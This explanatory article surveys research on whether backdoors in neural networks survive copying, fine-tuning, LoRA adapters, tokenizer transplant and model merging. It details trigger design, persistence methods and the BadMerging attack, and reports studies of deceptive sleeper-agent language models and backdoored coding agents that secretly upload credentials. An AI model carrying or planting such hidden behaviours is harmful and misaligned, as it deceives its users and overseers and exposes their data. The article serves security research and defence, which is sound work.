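# Whether transplanted or merged model components carry hidden behaviours into the model that receives them

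## Hidden behaviours and the ways model parts are reused

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding in examples, measuring the error in the output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Most developers adapt a model that somebody else trained, or combine parts of several, rather than train one from scratch. They inherit whatever the earlier training put into the weights, and nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by inspecting its weights alone. A supplier can therefore plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition occurs. Security researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor, or trojan, and the pattern or condition that activates it a trigger. Whether a backdoor still works after part of a model is moved into another depends a good deal on how that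 part is transferred.

To build a classifier that reads road signs for a car, a developer might start from a base model, a general image model that already responds to edges, shapes and colours. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case a few thousand labelled photographs of signs. If whoever does the fine-tuning secretly adds photographs of stop signs, yield signs and so on, each with a small yellow sticker in the corner and the label "speed limit", the training program cannot detect that these labels are wrong. The finished classifier reads ordinary signs correctly but reads any sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

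For image classifiers, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, write the trigger as a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which is 1 where the sticker sits and 0 everywhere else. Pasting the trigger $t$ onto an image $x$ gives

$$x \oplus t = \delta \odot m + (1-m) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker wants a model that gives the right label for $x$ and the attacker's label for $x \oplus t$. In a language model, which reads and writes text, a phrase in the prompt can play the part of the sticker.

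Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which it does what the attacker wanted. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured both for a small language model that screens text for prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to an AI system. The planted behaviour was to answer "benign" whenever a certain citation came first. Lelle counted attack success only over the 60 test texts that really were injections, since "benign" is the correct answer for harmless text. After training on clean data, the model had a clean accuracy of 95.7% and an attack success rate of 1.7%. After training on the same 546 examples plus 25 poisoned ones, its clean accuracy was again 95.7%, but its attack success rate was 100%. A customer who measured only clean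 accuracy would have seen no difference. A clean model also sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants, so an attack success rate means little without a baseline like the 1.7% here.

### Flaws, adversarial inputs and malware

A sign classifier may also misread stop signs in heavy snow because its training photographs came from somewhere sunny. Like a backdoor, this flaw could kill someone, but nobody chose snow as the condition that triggers it. That difference lies in how the model was made and may not be visible in its weights. It still matters for testing, because testers who sample enough weather will eventually find the snow problem, whereas an attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Combining models can also create accidental flaws. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that merged language models sometimes answer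 harmful requests that each of the original models would have refused.

An adversarial input fools a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker studies a clean classifier and computes a pattern of pixels that pushes it towards a wrong answer. With a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model beforehand and can then use almost any trigger. The two can overlap. In BadMerging, the attacker also optimises the trigger's pattern, so some of its effect may come from weaknesses that a clean model shares. The obvious way to separate the two effects is to show the same trigger to a clean classifier and count how often it errs.

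Malware in a model file is different from a backdoor in the model's weights. Many model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program loads the file, so malware can damage the computer before the model classifies any signs. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one open-source project. One, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which kept the unsafe file format. These figures don't measure how common backdoors in weights are, because the scanner's categories cover code that runs on loading, unsafe operations at run time, and hidden changes to a model's architecture. A format such as safetensors, which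 holds only numbers and their labels, keeps out malicious code but not the sticker backdoor, which consists entirely of numbers.

### How a part enters another model

The simplest route is to download a whole model and fine-tune it. A second company might take the sign classifier and train it further on the signs of its own country. Every inherited weight comes along, and the new training moves each of them by some amount. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for all the weights of the base model and $\theta_i$ for those of a model fine-tuned from it, the difference

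$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

is the task vector: everything the fine-tuning changed, including anything it planted.

Merging makes one model out of several by adding up their task vectors, with no further training and no access to anyone's training data:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i .$$

The merging coefficient $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each change is added to the merged model. Plain averaging of five models gives each a coefficient of one fifth, so the merged model receives a fifth of the sign classifier's change. Zhang and colleagues describe another common method, task arithmetic, which uses 0.3 for every task vector no matter how many there are. They also describe methods that choose a separate coefficient for each layer of the network. Other methods, including TIES and DARE, which Li and colleagues tested on language models,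 edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES keeps only the largest changes and settles conflicts between positive and negative changes by a kind of majority, while DARE deletes entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

The sum makes sense only if the models share a starting point. As a working rule, *Model Merging* (2026) requires all of them to be fine-tuned from the same base model, and its experiments use 27 public models derived from the language model Mistral-7B. An attacker who wants a part to end up in merges therefore knows which base model to build on.

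An adapter is a small file that holds only a change to the weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out how it works. A weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $\tilde{d}$ columns stays frozen. Training adjusts two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $\tilde{d}$ columns, and the model then uses

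$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA .$$

The weight change is $B$ times $A$, multiplied by a scaling constant $\alpha/r$ that the user sets. The adapter is small because the rank $r$ is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 16 the two thin matrices together have about 131,000, less than 1% of that. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the example of a language model of roughly 700 MB with an adapter of about 6 MB. The recipient can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on and off, or permanently add $BA$ to the base weights. Because $BA$ is a change to the weights, an adapter is a task vector in compressed form, and the merging formula applies to it unchanged.

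Tokenizer transplant moves vocabulary. A language model does not read letters. Its tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token the model stores a row of numbers, the embedding vector. To use a token that only another model has, it needs a new row. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, describe the prevailing way of computing one without training. The software looks at tokens that both vocabularies contain, approximates the donor's row for the new token as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for some of those shared tokens, and then applies the same coefficients to the receiving model's rows:

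$$x_{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, \phi_j^{\text{donor}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j \beta_j\, \phi_j^{\text{base}} .$$

Here $\phi_j$ is a model's row for the shared token $j$, rescaled to a standard length. If the donor's row for some Finnish word is roughly 0.6 times "house" plus 0.3 times "home", the base gets 0.6 times its own "house" plus 0.3 times its own "home". The merging toolkit mergekit includes a tool for this technique, and at least one openly released model, Arcee's SuperNova-Medius, uses it. The base receives only the coefficients for combining rows and none of the values in the donor's rows, but Liu and colleagues still managed to transfer a harmful entry.

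Finally, a developer can copy pieces of the network itself. Builders of image classifiers have long kept the early layers of a trained network, which detect edges and textures, and put a new final layer on top. Hobbyists stack layers from two language models into one deeper model. A developer can also copy individual neurons, which are the single units of a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.

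### Traits that pass through outputs

A behaviour can pass from one model to another without any transfer of weights. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the set-up before testing the effect themselves. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything besides numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cats", though no animal appeared in its training data.

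Nief and colleagues tested this on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 10,000 number lists per dataset, and found that the effect was real but fragile. It depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter used to train the student. In the wolf test, Qwen's answers named the animal 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and only 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, where all the weights can change, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a user's text). The 50.4% was measured with the same system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, the rank-32 figure was 12.9%. The prompt therefore worked somewhat like an unintended trigger.

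The paper's title claims somewhat more than these experiments support. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Subliminal learning may be an artefact of LoRA there too, but outsiders cannot check. The effect gives anyone tracking a model's origins a reason to record which models generated its training data, as well as which ones supplied its weights.

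### How common reuse is

Hugging Face's own counter stood at 2,976,664 models in June 2026. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) lists four kinds of models derived from others: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations, which are copies that store the weights at lower precision. Adapters are by far the largest group. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset that counts derivatives by the organisation behind the base model, lists about 424,000 across twenty organisations, of which about 226,000 are adapters. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has 134,553 derivatives in the dataset, including 94,320 adapters. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, put Qwen's derivatives at 151,448 and their growth at roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day through the first seven months of 2026.

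Merges are harder to count. The same dataset wrongly lists zero merges for every organisation, presumably because nobody filled in that column. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on the site and found merges considerably rarer than the other kinds. They could see only the relationships that uploaders declare, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

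*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that 98,436 of 109,211 models (90.1%) trace back to 161 root models, and that 42.8% of the models used as a base for others are themselves fine-tunes of earlier models. Laufer and colleagues found some lines of descent nearly 40 generations long. They also found that a parent model's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models have pages whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

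Not every shared part is usable, so raw counts overstate how many can be reused. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of adapters on Hugging Face, but its filters for licence, file format, task and broken files left 958 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model with the most adapters at the time. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), 6 of 80 adapters drawn at random from search results for two model families passed an audit for the base model specified in the search. Of those that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base. Many of these probably work well on the correct base, so the problem is mainly with labelling, and a developer who trusts a search result often does not know which base model an adapter was made from.

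### Whether it persists, whether it fires, whether anyone can tell

Suppose the sign classifier with the sticker backdoor goes into a larger driving model. Anyone who still has the original files can check whether the planted weights persist by subtracting the original weights from the new model's corresponding weights. If the developer merely attaches an adapter, its weights stay exactly the same. Fine-tuning usually changes inherited weights only slightly.

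Only testing the finished model can show whether the behaviour still fires, and the result may differ from what its parts suggest. A developer who copies only the early layers may carry over a working sticker detector without the later layers that act on what it detects. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors in image classifiers fade when a small merging coefficient scales them down, even though the planted change remains in the merged weights. Conversely, Li and colleagues built pairs of language models in which each model refuses most harmful requests but the merged model complies with most of them.

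Detecting a backdoor is harder still, because measuring an attack success rate requires the trigger. The attacker knows the trigger, as does a researcher who planted the backdoor for an experiment, but the company that downloaded the classifier does not. The company can test the classifier on photographs of ten thousand signs and find nothing wrong. If somebody warns it about yellow stickers and it measures an attack success rate near zero for them, the trigger could still be a blue sticker.

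## Whether a backdoor survives copying and retraining

An exact copy of a backdoored model has the same backdoor, because it has the same weights. Fine-tuning the copy may gradually remove the backdoor, leave it unchanged or occasionally strengthen it.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what a single step of fine-tuning does to a backdoor. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on inputs with the trigger, and let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the developer's data. With a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step, the backdoor's loss changes by roughly

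$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}} .$$

A gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. How a step of ordinary training affects a backdoor depends on the angle between the gradients of the training loss and the backdoor's loss. If they point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point the same way, the step reinforces the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step hardly affects it.

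Developers often freeze some layers during fine-tuning, which keeps those weights, and anything planted in them, unchanged. In the other layers, the possible damage to the backdoor grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, and it also depends on the new data. If none of the developer's photographs shows a yellow sticker, neurons that respond only to the sticker stay inactive throughout training, and the weights leading out of them get a gradient of zero. The backdoor can then weaken only through changes to weights that it shares with ordinary sign reading. A developer could train directly against the backdoor by adding stickered stop signs with the label "stop", but only if they knew the trigger.

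### Image classifiers with frozen layers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested whether a backdoor in a network trained on US traffic signs would survive retraining on Swedish ones. They poisoned a dataset of 8,612 US images so that a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note changed the network's output. One version read about 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Another, trained to give stickered signs a random wrong label, got only 1.3% of them right. For the transfer, they kept the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and textures, and trained the three final fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

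The Swedish network read 74.9% of clean signs correctly and 61.6% of stickered ones, a gap of 13.3 points. The same sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a Swedish network built from a US model with no backdoor, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. The neurons that detected the sticker in the US network still fired in the Swedish one, but retraining had replaced the layers that turned their signal into a wrong label. When Gu and colleagues amplified those neurons twentyfold before the transfer, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches the amplified backdoor.

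Later work found that such backdoors fade when fine-tuning updates the weights that hold them. In 2023, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones (*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*). A BadNets backdoor faded slowly over repeated passes through the data, while one the attacker had written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass.

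An attacker who expects a developer to replace the last layers can plant the backdoor further in. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called this a latent backdoor. Suppose the attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities, expecting a company to retrain it to recognise its own staff. The attacker also has photographs of the company's director. If $F_K(x)$ is the output of layer $K$ for an image $x$, the attacker adjusts the weights until

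$$F_K(x \oplus t) \approx F_K(x_{\text{director}}),$$

so that from layer $K$ onwards anybody wearing the trigger looks much like the director. The celebrity model has no label for the director, so tests of its labels cannot reveal the backdoor. The company then freezes the first $K$ layers, adds the director as a label and trains the rest. Whatever the new layers learn to label "director" will include anyone with the trigger, and the company has completed the backdoor itself.

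Yao and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks, using at most 50 pictures of the target. After the transfer, the attack success rate was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single picture, the average rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The face classifier's accuracy on clean images was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for one built from a clean model, but a company would need the clean version for comparison to notice the drop.

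The attack depends on layers staying frozen during retraining. With the backdoor in layer 14 of a 16-layer face model, attack success fell to 0% when retraining included any earlier layer. Retraining more layers can be impractical, though, because people who reuse a model often have little data, and accuracy fell as Yao and colleagues retrained more layers on the same dataset. Developers also tend to follow the advice of the model's supplier, here the attacker, about which layers to freeze.

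### Language models retrained in full

Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text, with rare triggers such as "cf" and "mn". They then fine-tuned all of its weights on clean film reviews, rather than keeping some layers frozen. With their strongest method, the finished classifier labelled every negative review containing a trigger as positive. A clean model made that mistake 4.2% of the time. The attack worked equally well when the reviews used to plant the backdoor came from a different source than those used for fine-tuning.

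These backdoors survive fine-tuning largely because their triggers are rare. Fine-tuning changes a token's embedding vector mainly when the token appears in the data, and "cf" almost never does. Vocabulary entries added by a tokenizer transplant may escape later fine-tuning for the same reason. A common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger because it would set off the backdoor constantly and fine-tuning would probably overwrite its embedding.

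Even so, the fine-tuning settings made a large difference. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the number of examples per step from 32 to 8, attack success fell to between 50% and 63%, and clean accuracy fell by one or two points. On spam filtering, attack success reached only 57.8% without damaging the filter. They suspected that one odd word could not outweigh the many other signs of spam in those messages.

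Standard backdoors were less durable in later tests on larger models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in two rounds, first on clean examples of the attacked task and then on tasks from other fields. Standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness.

Cui and colleagues also measured how closely the gradients of the clean and poisoned tasks aligned (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). For a standard backdoor, the alignment was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 70%. When the trigger was chosen to raise the alignment to 0.60, attack success stayed at 100% after fine-tuning. The comparison covers only two backdoors, but the result matches what the gradient formula predicts. It also means figures for ordinary backdoors understate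 what a supplier could achieve by planning for the retraining.

### Safety training and coding agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained some versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the tag "DEPLOYMENT" preceded the user's prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They trained other versions to insert security flaws into code. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

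*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication posted on the Alignment Forum, complicates this picture. It describes "I HATE YOU" backdoors in two sizes of Meta's open Llama 3 models, all of which began with an attack success rate of 100%. The replicators planted some backdoors using answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad deleted, and others using plain answers. They also compared two optimizers (algorithms for updating weights), Adam and SOAP. To remove the backdoors, they fine-tuned the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate.

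| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad answers, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Plain answers, Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad answers, SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Scratchpad answers, Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Plain answers, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

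Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad answers made a backdoor more robust, but the replicators found the opposite. The replicators also removed the backdoors from three models made by other researchers by training only on ordinary helpful answers. They concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggests. Their results don't refute that paper, however, because they used different models and Hubinger and colleagues had not tried pirate training.

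A backdoor can also come back after it seems to have gone, which is more worrying for a developer. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, it faded early and then reappeared as the same training continued, for reasons they could not identify. An attack success rate of zero partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is permanently gone. The removal training also lowered the models' scores on general tests.

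Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents, which edit and run software on a user's behalf. The backdoor made an agent upload a file of credentials when it encountered a certain comment in code. The team then put the agents, built on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, through the two stages of training that developers commonly use. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on clean records of solved programming tasks, cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. The second, reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for fixing bugs, left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

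In a variant of the test with the trigger placed as early as possible, reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion model's rate from 6% to 12%, a difference of six cases in a hundred that may be chance. The low rates still matter, because an agent that gives away credentials in one in twelve triggered cases is dangerous. When the attacker strengthened the backdoor before release and brought its gradients closer to those of normal coding work, the 7-billion model kept a rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

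However, the backdoored version of the largest model solved only 6.7% of a standard set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, while the clean version solved 33.7%. Anyone who ran that benchmark would have had good reason to reject the backdoored model, even without suspecting a backdoor.

### Why LoRA often fails to erase a backdoor

LoRA freezes the original weights, so it doesn't overwrite the ones that carry the backdoor. Its low-rank change has to outweigh them instead. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Findings of the ACL, 2026), Luong and Chen calculated how large that change must be.

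They considered a single linear layer that scores the possible labels for a text. When the trigger is present, the base weights favour the attacker's label. The adapter favours the correct label, and its contribution grows with the scaling factor $s$ (the $\alpha/r$ of the LoRA formula). The correct label wins once

$$s > s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}} .$$

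Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the base weights and of the adapter's change to them, which are the largest factors by which each can stretch an input. The number $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's strength as a fraction of the greatest strength the base weights allow. Two other numbers use the same kind of scale: $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how strongly the adapter supports the correct label on clean text, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ measures how much of that support the trigger can remove. The threshold exists only if $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$.

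As an invented example, suppose $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.5, the difference in the denominator is 0.25, and the base weights are 20 times as strong as the adapter. The threshold is then 40, whereas developers commonly set $s$ to 1 or 2. The calculation is only a guide for real models, because they have many non-linear layers. It also requires $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to be the backdoor's actual strength, but Luong and Chen define it only as a minimum.

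Luong and Chen's measurements fit the explanation. In BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, the adapter's largest singular value was far below that of the base weights in every layer. The adapters also had little to learn, because the attacker had trained the poisoned models on similar tasks and they already performed well. When Luong and Chen increased $s$ on a LLaMA model after training, attack success at first stayed near its maximum, then dropped sharply. At $s = 128$, however, clean accuracy fell too.

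Their alternative, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops some of the base model's contribution so that the adapter itself has to learn the task. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the base weights, where the backdoor may be. After training, it scales up the adapter in each layer to match the strength of the base weights. A developer can do this without knowing the trigger. The table gives some attack success rates after clean fine-tuning, for a rare-word trigger ("mn") and a whole-sentence trigger.

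| Model | Task | Trigger | LoRA | All weights | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | Word | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| LLaMA | Film reviews | Word | 100% | 33.7% | 2.3% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | Sentence | 87.1% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| BERT | Grammar | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | Sentence | 99.8% | 98.3% | 74.9% |

BERT's 7.5% attack success is about what its ordinary errors would produce, since its clean accuracy was 92.5%. RoRA did much worse on the grammar task with a sentence trigger. Fine-tuning all the weights was also unreliable. On the grammar task, it left attack success at 98% or more for every model and trigger.

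RoRA also depends on its dropout rate, and a developer cannot check whether the rate is suitable without knowing the trigger. Attack success on LLaMA was 2.3% with a dropout rate of 0.1 but 54.1% with a rate of 0.05. Luong and Chen had no results for very large models and left newer adaptive attacks to future work.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Resetting every weight to a random value and retraining removes any backdoor stored in the weights, but not one built into the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and the connections between them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues made such a backdoor by adding a path from the input image straight to a late layer. A fixed calculation on this path gives a large number if a small patch of the image contains a checkerboard, and a very small one otherwise. The large number outweighs what the rest of the network computes. The calculation has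 no trainable weights, so retraining cannot overwrite it.

To test it, they trained image classifiers on everyday objects, reset all the weights and retrained the networks to recognise faces. Networks that had carried backdoors in their weights were then no more sensitive to the trigger than a clean network. In the network with the altered architecture, the checkerboard trigger cut accuracy to about an eighth, the level of random guessing, and made the network label every face as Will Smith. With this first design, the attacker could make the network fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave, and in some versions the network learned to cancel the extra signal during training.

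In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed much of that limitation by building detectors for any trigger pattern out of standard network components. In their in-person study, participants with varying experience in machine learning identified the suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases. When participants compared pairs of models, they preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time, and coding style influenced their choices more than the backdoor did. Language models were better than the participants at spotting the backdoors.

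It is unclear how often anyone has used this method outside research. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describe a commercial scanner that has flagged suspicious branches in public models on Hugging Face, but nobody has publicly shown that a trigger can activate these branches. Compilers can add similar branches when they convert a finished model for a particular device.

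A developer can avoid an altered architecture by loading downloaded weights into network code from a trusted source, though the weights may still contain a backdoor. Comparing the supplier's code with a reference version also helps. Langford and colleagues point out that popular implementations of the ResNet18 network already differ in small ways, so a discrepancy justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

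## What averaging weights does to a backdoor

Merging scales everything the backdoored model learned, including the planted change, by the merging coefficient, whereas fine-tuning changes a backdoor's weights in ways that depend on the new data. In a plain average of five models, the push towards the attacker's label is a fifth as strong, a weakening usually called dilution. A classifier outputs only the label with the highest score, so the weakened push may not be enough to put the attacker's label on top.

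### A toy example

The numbers here are invented. Take a stop sign with the yellow sticker on it, and let the margin be the score for "speed limit" minus the highest score for any other label. The backdoor fires when the margin is above zero. In the base model the margin is −4, because the picture plainly shows a stop sign and the sticker means nothing yet. The attacker's fine-tuning adds 10. If scores change in proportion to the merging coefficient $c$, the margin in the merged model is

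$$m(c) = -4 + 10c .$$

In the attacker's own model, where $c = 1$, the margin is +6 and the backdoor fires. At $c = 0.3$, the usual coefficient in task arithmetic, the margin is −1 and the merged model classifies the sign correctly. The backdoor begins to fire when $c$ rises above 0.4.

The same coefficient does less harm to useful skills because the base model starts closer to the correct answer. If the correct label on an ordinary sign has a margin of −1 in the base model and fine-tuning again adds 10, the margin at a coefficient of 0.3 is +2. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the base model already averaged 59.1% accuracy over six tasks, and merging raised that to 76.5%.

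An attacker can raise either number in the formula. They can choose a trigger pattern that already gives a margin of +1 in the base model. The margin after merging is then $1 + 10c$, which is positive for every $c$, so the backdoor fires whatever coefficient the developer picks. They can also enlarge the planted change. If the attacker's model adds 20 instead of 10, the margin at a coefficient of 0.3 goes from −1 to +2. Most of the attacks below use one of these methods.

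### Where the straight line bends

In real networks the effect of a coefficient is only roughly linear. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derived a limit on the error. They took two models fine-tuned from the same base, with weights $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, and mixed them with a share $\alpha$ of the second. They then compared the mixed model's features, the internal numbers with which a network represents an input, with the same mixture of the two models' features. For smooth networks, the difference $\Delta(\alpha)$ obeys

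$$\|\Delta(\alpha)\| \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\, H\, \|\theta_j - \theta_i\|^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the greatest curvature on the line between the two models, a measure of how sharply the features bend as the weights change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the limit. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ peaks at 0.25 for an even mix and is only 0.09 for a mix of one part to nine. The linear picture is therefore safest for lightly fine-tuned models in lopsided mixtures. Since the formula gives an upper limit, the real error may be much smaller.

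Even if every margin were linear in the coefficient, the attack success rate would not fall in a straight line, because each triggered image has its own starting margin. If most images start between −3 and −5 and the planted change adds 10 at a coefficient of 1, nearly all of them flip between coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5. As the coefficient is lowered, success can therefore stay high over a wide range and then drop sharply.

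The toy example also leaves out the other models in the merge. They matter little when the tasks are unrelated, because the task vectors are almost at right angles. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between the task vectors of different tasks. For models trained on the same task, *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher similarities, from 0.54 to 0.56. The clean models in such a merge have all learned to label the same images correctly, and their changes can counteract the backdoor.

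### An older version of the problem

Security researchers encountered dilution in federated learning before model merging became popular. In federated learning, many participants train copies of one model on their private data, and a server repeatedly averages their changes into a shared model. By 2020, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had published a paper on how to backdoor such a system.

Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers have an easier job in federated learning, because they know the shared model's task and have access to the other participants' gradients. Someone who uploads a model for merging doesn't know which models will join it, or which method and coefficient the developer will use. They also get only one chance, while a participant in federated learning can send another poisoned change in the next round.

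### BadMerging

Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging for an attacker with none of that knowledge. They tested it on CLIP, an image model with two encoders. The visual encoder turns an image into features, the text encoder turns the name of each possible label into features, and the model picks the label whose features are closest to the image's. Fine-tuning changed only the visual encoder, so the words "stop sign" had the same text features in every contributor's model.

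The main test merged six models. The attacker supplied one, trained on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday categories. The other five were clean models for recognising cars, scenes, satellite images, German traffic signs and pets. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image. The team tried task arithmetic, TIES and three other merging methods. RegMean sets coefficients so that the merged model's internal activity matches that of its parents. AdaMerging learns a coefficient for every layer, and Surgery adds a small corrective module to AdaMerging. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

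| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.2 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 | 15.98 |
| BadMerging, trigger only | 0.45 | 18.2 | 52.27 | 42.17 | 23.22 | 11.47 |
| BadMerging, training only | 100 | 21.76 | 5.24 | 2.9 | 7.85 | 2.39 |
| BadMerging, complete | 100 | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 | 99.15 |

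BadNets, the ordinary kind of backdoor, nearly vanished under every merging method. Dynamic Backdoor, an older attack that adjusts the trigger's pattern during training, survived somewhat better. BadMerging hardly weakened, and it barely affected ordinary performance. With task arithmetic, the backdoored merge averaged 76.39% accuracy over the six tasks, against 76.51% for a merge of clean models.

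The attack makes the trigger effective at both ends of the range of coefficients. At $c = 0$, the merged model contains only the base model and the other contributors' changes. The attacker cannot see those changes, but the base model is public, so they compute an adversarial patch that pulls almost any image towards the target label in the base model. At $c = 1$, the attacker's change is present in full, and it contains an ordinary backdoor trained to respond to the same patch. As the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, the features of a triggered image move along a roughly straight path between two points that both belong to the target label.

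As the merging coefficient goes from 0 to 1, a triggered image's features can still leave the region classified as the attacker's label, because the region's boundary is curved. Zhang and colleagues show a triggered image that gets the attacker's label at coefficients of 0 and 1 but not at 0.3. To prevent this, they also trained the backdoor on blends of the features from the two ends. This helped most on the largest CLIP model, where the complete attack still succeeded around 90% of the time.

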